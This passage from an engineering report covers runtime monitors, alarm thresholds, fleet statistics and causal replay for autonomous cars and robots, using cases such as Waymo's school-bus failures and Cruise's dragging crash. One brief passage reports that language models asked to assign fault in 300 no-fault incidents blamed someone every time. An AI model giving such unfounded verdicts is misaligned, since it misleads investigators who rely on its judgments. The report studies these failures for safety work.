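On the highway, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash, but the monitor's task was to detect crashes only up to three seconds ahead. At least half of the highway crashes therefore got their first alarm when the researchers' own labels still counted the situation as safe. A monitor that raises alarms in 42 of 50 safe runs will catch many crashes by luck.

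Cheng and colleagues also tried a monitor that learned what Apollo's messages look like in crash-free driving and raised an alarm when they looked unusual. It missed 17 of the 99 junction crashes. This method is poorly suited to coherent-logic failures in particular, because the messages may look normal until the car hits something.

### Setting a threshold for a robot arm

*FailureSpot* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language-action models that gives the robot a failure score at every moment. A single threshold for that score works badly because a robot arm's movements change so much during a task. The researchers therefore use scores from successful runs that they kept out of training to set a threshold that varies during the task, so that only a chosen share of successful runs would exceed it. They also mark when each failed run started to go wrong so that they can measure the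 alarm's delay, since even a correct alarm is useless if it sounds after the glass has hit the floor.

Even a well-set limit can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at two of them. If 5 percent of successful runs exceed the limit, the robot's owner gets about ten false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and may soon stop checking them.

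The chosen share also holds only while the successful runs resemble the robot's current work. New lighting or a different table can raise the scores of runs that are going well or leave the scores of failing runs low. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by also training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes.

### When the monitor depends on the same perception

The monitor in *EvoEye* uses Apollo's own data about its surroundings. If Apollo's perception misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian will also be missing from the monitor's data, although the monitor may still detect other signs of a problem.

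How much a monitor needs inputs independent of the system depends on where the failure starts. In the school bus events of autumn 2025, Waymo's software had evidently detected the bus's signals, because the cars stopped. A monitor using the same perception could have caught them moving off again. In Austin in January 2026, however, the system treated the signals as off after a remote agent's wrong answer, so a monitor that took this status from the system would not have raised an alarm. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that used the system's predicted paths would have missed the danger until very late, while one that used the pedestrian's measured positions could have detected that she was crossing.

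A separate source of evidence helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. Suppose the car's main cameras miss one stop arm in 100, and so does the monitor's camera. If the misses are independent, both fail in one encounter out of 10,000. If low sun causes half of the misses and blinds both at once, they fail together in at least one encounter out of 200, so the second camera reduces misses by at most half.

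A physical limit avoids much of this problem. Feng and colleagues' survey *From bits to atoms* recommends backing up software checks with hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. A device that caps a robot arm's force works the same way whether or not the robot has detected the person in front of it. But no simple cap could determine when a car should wait for a bus.

### When the response is itself unsafe

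A monitor can respond quickly, but choosing the right response is harder. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor that overrides a faulty adaptive cruise controller when the car's speed is too high for its distance from the car ahead. The monitor took an average of 4.67 milliseconds to respond to each event, during which a car at 25 metres a second travels about 12 centimetres.

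*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from LAV, an open-source driving system that won a simulated driving competition in 2021. LAV has a separate check that uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and overrides the planned movement if the estimate exceeds 0.1. In one simulation, a red truck looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, so the car made an emergency stop in the middle of a roundabout, where the next car could have run into it.

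Uber suppressed hard braking for a second to avoid this kind of false alarm, and the Tempe crash showed the danger of braking too late. No threshold avoids both errors, but engineers can make them less harmful by matching the response to the situation. Holding a stopped car in place for a few more seconds does little harm, so a monitor can do that on weak evidence. It should need stronger evidence to brake hard at 60 mph, and could ease off the accelerator first.

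### Finding a change in fleet data

Some failures look harmless one at a time. An unusual situation may explain why a single car passed a school bus, but a sudden rise in such events suggests that something has changed. The usual first test is to estimate how often chance alone would produce the rise.

If a fleet averages three events of some kind a month, and the events are independent, the probability of exactly k events in a month is e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!. Adding the probabilities for zero to eight gives 99.6 percent. Nine or more events would therefore occur by chance in about 0.4 percent of months, or about once in 22 years, so a company that counted nine would have good reason to investigate.

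The same test misses most smaller changes. If a software release doubles the rate to six a month, the count reaches nine in only 15 percent of months, and if it triples the rate, in 54 percent. Counting over three months makes the test more sensitive. The normal count is then nine, and an alarm set at 19 would be less likely to go off by chance than the monthly one, yet would catch a doubled rate 44 percent of the time. But the cars would have to drive with the fault for three months first.

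Tracking many kinds of event brings back false alarms. If a company tracks 100 kinds, each expected to occur three times a month, then in about a third of months at least one kind will occur nine or more times even if nothing has changed. The company could require a higher count, which would make the test even slower, or treat nine as a reason to watch the recordings rather than recall the cars.

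The expected count also changes with exposure. If robotaxis meet twice as many stopped school buses when the school term starts, the expected count rises from three to six even though the cars drive exactly as before. A release that doubled the rate of mistakes would have the same effect. Analysts can distinguish the two by dividing events by bus encounters. Dividing by miles would not work, because the cars meet few school buses per mile in July.

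The hardest choice is what to count. Counting every time a car moves past a stopped school bus, and having people review the video, would be safer than relying on collisions or on the software's reading of the stop arm. Counting collisions would have missed the failures in the autumn of 2025, because no collisions occurred. Counting the times a car moved while its software registered an active stop arm would have caught those failures but missed the Austin event in January, when the software treated the signals as off. Reviewing every pass takes more work and still depends on the software recognising a bus.

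### Who noticed first

Companies have the most data, but people outside them were often the first to notice failures. The table lists the earliest recorded notice for several of the cases.

| Event | First known to notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Honking in San Francisco, 2024 | Neighbours | They complained, and Waymo changed the software |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Cruise's remote staff, within seconds | The company left the dragging out of its first reports to regulators |
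| School buses, autumn 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring, or the police | A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation |
| School buses after the remedy | The Austin school district, on 1 December | It told reporters that the fix had not worked |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | A fire crew that had to move a car at 2:20 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280, 2026 | The California Highway Patrol | Officers blocked the car |

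The third row is uncertain because of how Waymo described the discovery. In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo credits field monitoring with identifying the first event, three days before the first citation, but its engineers recognised the pattern only in October. The report therefore does not show that anyone at Waymo understood the problem before the police and schools started complaining.

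The table probably makes companies look worse at detection than they are, because problems they find and fix themselves may never become public, while neighbours' complaints do. Still, in these cases outsiders had evidence that the companies lacked or had not yet acted on. For example, the enforcement cameras on Austin's buses record a passing car regardless of what the car's software detects.

Mandatory reporting reveals only some of these failures. An order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at or shortly before the impact. The order doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance. Even when a company reports a crash, the report can omit the most important detail, as Cruise's first reports did.

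Recall reports cover defects that have not yet caused a crash, but a company files one only after deciding, or being made to accept, that a safety defect exists. In the school bus case, that took Waymo 71 days from the first known event. Regulators could ask companies directly for reports of events without a crash. California's utilities commission already defines a stoppage, which made it possible to count stoppages during the blackout. Counting illegal school bus passes would also require a definition, and a way to check the count against footage from cameras that the company does not control.

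### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

After an incident, investigators need to know what each module produced as well as what the car did. With recordings of the messages between modules, they can rebuild the event in simulation, change one thing, and see whether the failure still happens.

The ROCAS method does this in four stages, shown here with the car in the roundabout. The first recreates the stop in a simulator. The second changes the surroundings until the car no longer stops, which identified the red truck. The third compares the recordings with and without the truck to find the first module whose output differs. The fourth changes only that module's settings, because Apollo alone has more than 1,100 settings and trying them all would take too long. Raising LAV's braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 let the car drive through, while raising its maximum speed made no difference.

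Feng, Ye and colleagues tested the method on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and report that it found the responsible setting efficiently. But it looks for one outside object and one wrong setting, so it would describe a conflict between two features that each work correctly as a wrong setting. Replay shows only that a change would have prevented this accident, and the same change could cause another. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, LAV might drive through a real red light that is barely visible in its camera image.

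Recordings are long and mostly irrelevant to the accident. *ACAV* (2024) describes a tool that discards the irrelevant parts of an Apollo recording, finds the moments that mattered for safety and checks them for five types of causal fault.

Replay also requires assumptions about how other road users would behave. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a collision with a standard braking model in place of the tested car's software. If that model avoids the crash, the paper assigns responsibility to the tested car. The other vehicle follows its recorded path throughout, which is a fair approximation for a short encounter but a poor one when each car's movement changes the other's, as in the line of honking Waymo cars.

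### When more than one change would have prevented it

Replaying an incident often reveals several changes that would have prevented it. Removing the truck prevented the stop in the roundabout, and so did raising the threshold. A better-trained camera model would presumably have prevented it too. None of these factors is the only cause, and the choice of which to address depends partly on who can change it, because LAV's developers cannot keep red trucks off the road.

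The opposite problem, in which either of two causes is enough to produce the failure, is easier to miss. Suppose two controllers each send a command that would by itself swing a robot arm into a worker. If investigators remove only one command, the other still causes the injury, so testing one change at a time wrongly rules out both commands as causes.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses a measure of responsibility that handles both problems. A cause scores 1 / (|X| + |W|), where X is a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is any set of other facts that analysts must hold fixed while making that change. For the arm, X contains both commands and W is empty, so each command scores one half. In the Cruise dragging, correcting either the misplaced impact or the map would probably have kept the car still, so each error would score 1. Because the scores need not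 add up to 1, they are not shares of the blame.

Du and Chen built a benchmark of simulated incidents based on the patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. Their method made no errors on it, while deleting one action at a time failed completely when either of two causes was enough to produce the incident. Their method's score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated the correct answers from the same kind of causal model that the method uses. They also gave language models 300 incidents in which nobody was at fault, with "none" as a possible answer, and the models assigned fault every time.

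The method works only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, and it counts only influences that pass through recorded messages. The second limitation is serious for robots because their parts also affect one another physically. For example, Alice's brakes tilted its lidars.

Knowing what caused a failure does not determine who is culpable either. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. Similarly, in the argument over the Tempe crash, the NTSB and its critic Marc Green largely agree on what happened in the car but disagree about how much attention anyone can demand of an operator.

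### How often several modules are at fault

*MoDitector* gives some idea of how often a failure can be traced to a single module. It ran two existing search tools for six hours each on the driving system Pylot, then compared each module's output with the simulator's record of the actual scene. The planner was judged only by whether its path avoided the objects reported to it, so that it would not be blamed for errors it had received. Of the 98 failures found by the first tool, 47 could not be traced to one module, nor could 190 of the 265 found by the second.

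Two modules can both be wrong before a crash that only one of them caused, so the 48 and 72 percent figures do not measure how many failures came from interactions. Modules make small errors all the time, and most do no harm. When the researchers added small errors to one module's output in runs that had gone well, only 1 to 3 percent of the runs failed on average. Still, a rule that always names one faulty module would have worked poorly for about half of the failures or more.

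Studies of robots commonly use such rules anyway, because counting failures requires categories. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers choose one primary failure for each failed run. *RoboQuest* (2026) allows several failures per run, one for each requirement the robot did not meet, but gives each failure the first label whose rule matches, even if a later rule also matches. Consistent labels make results comparable, and the reviewers in the first study were largely consistent, but reviewers can agree on one primary cause even when a failure had two.

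The wrong label can also lead to the wrong repair. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI agents revised a robot's control program after watching it fail. In a tool-hanging task, an agent that learned only how each attempt ended kept blaming and revising the final reach, where the failure became visible, and the robot succeeded in 7 percent of new trials. Agents traced failures further back when they learned the result of each meaningful step, such as whether the grasp had worked. More detailed data on the arm's motion was less useful because it left out decisions such as how the robot had classified an object.

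### Two larger collections of failures

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, collected 885 bugs from 80 software projects for robots with learned control. They attributed only 11 (1.2 percent) to the interaction between modules. Another 124 came from misuse of the interfaces through which programs call one another, and some of those are also faults in how parts fit together. The collection is a poor test of how common interaction failures are, because it contains bugs that developers or users reported, mostly in terms of software, and a robot that smoothly follows the wrong rule may never prompt a report.

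Of the 118 bugs with causes specific to this kind of robot, 47 (40 percent) involved a symptom with more than one cause, which is consistent with the difficulty of identifying a single cause. Some of the study's totals do not add up (it gives 316 robot-specific symptoms, but its categories sum to 348), so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, studied Sentry, an underwater robot that surveys the deep sea, usually for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Its operators write a report on every dive. Something departed from the plan in 192 of 445 deployments (43 percent). Only 24 of those dives ended early. The robot finished its mission in the other 168, so a record of aborted missions alone would have left out seven out of eight deployments with a problem.

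Two of Thierauf and Scheutz's categories closely match the failures in this report. In one, the robot runs its code correctly and the result is still poor. In the other, every component works as expected, but one does not pass on something another needs. They do not publish how many dives fell into either category, but they state that hardware, software, the environment and human error all contributed substantially and that none accounted for a majority. Language models did the first sorting. Two models agreed on 68 percent of the classifications, and the researchers settled the rest by hand.

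One dive report for the robot Sentry describes an interaction that a fault log might not contain. The crew had attached a methane sensor to one side of the robot, and at speeds above 0.6 metres per second the sensor's drag pulled it off its planned lines. Sentry completed the survey, and its operators noticed the problem because the track wandered. They limited the robot's speed on the following dives.
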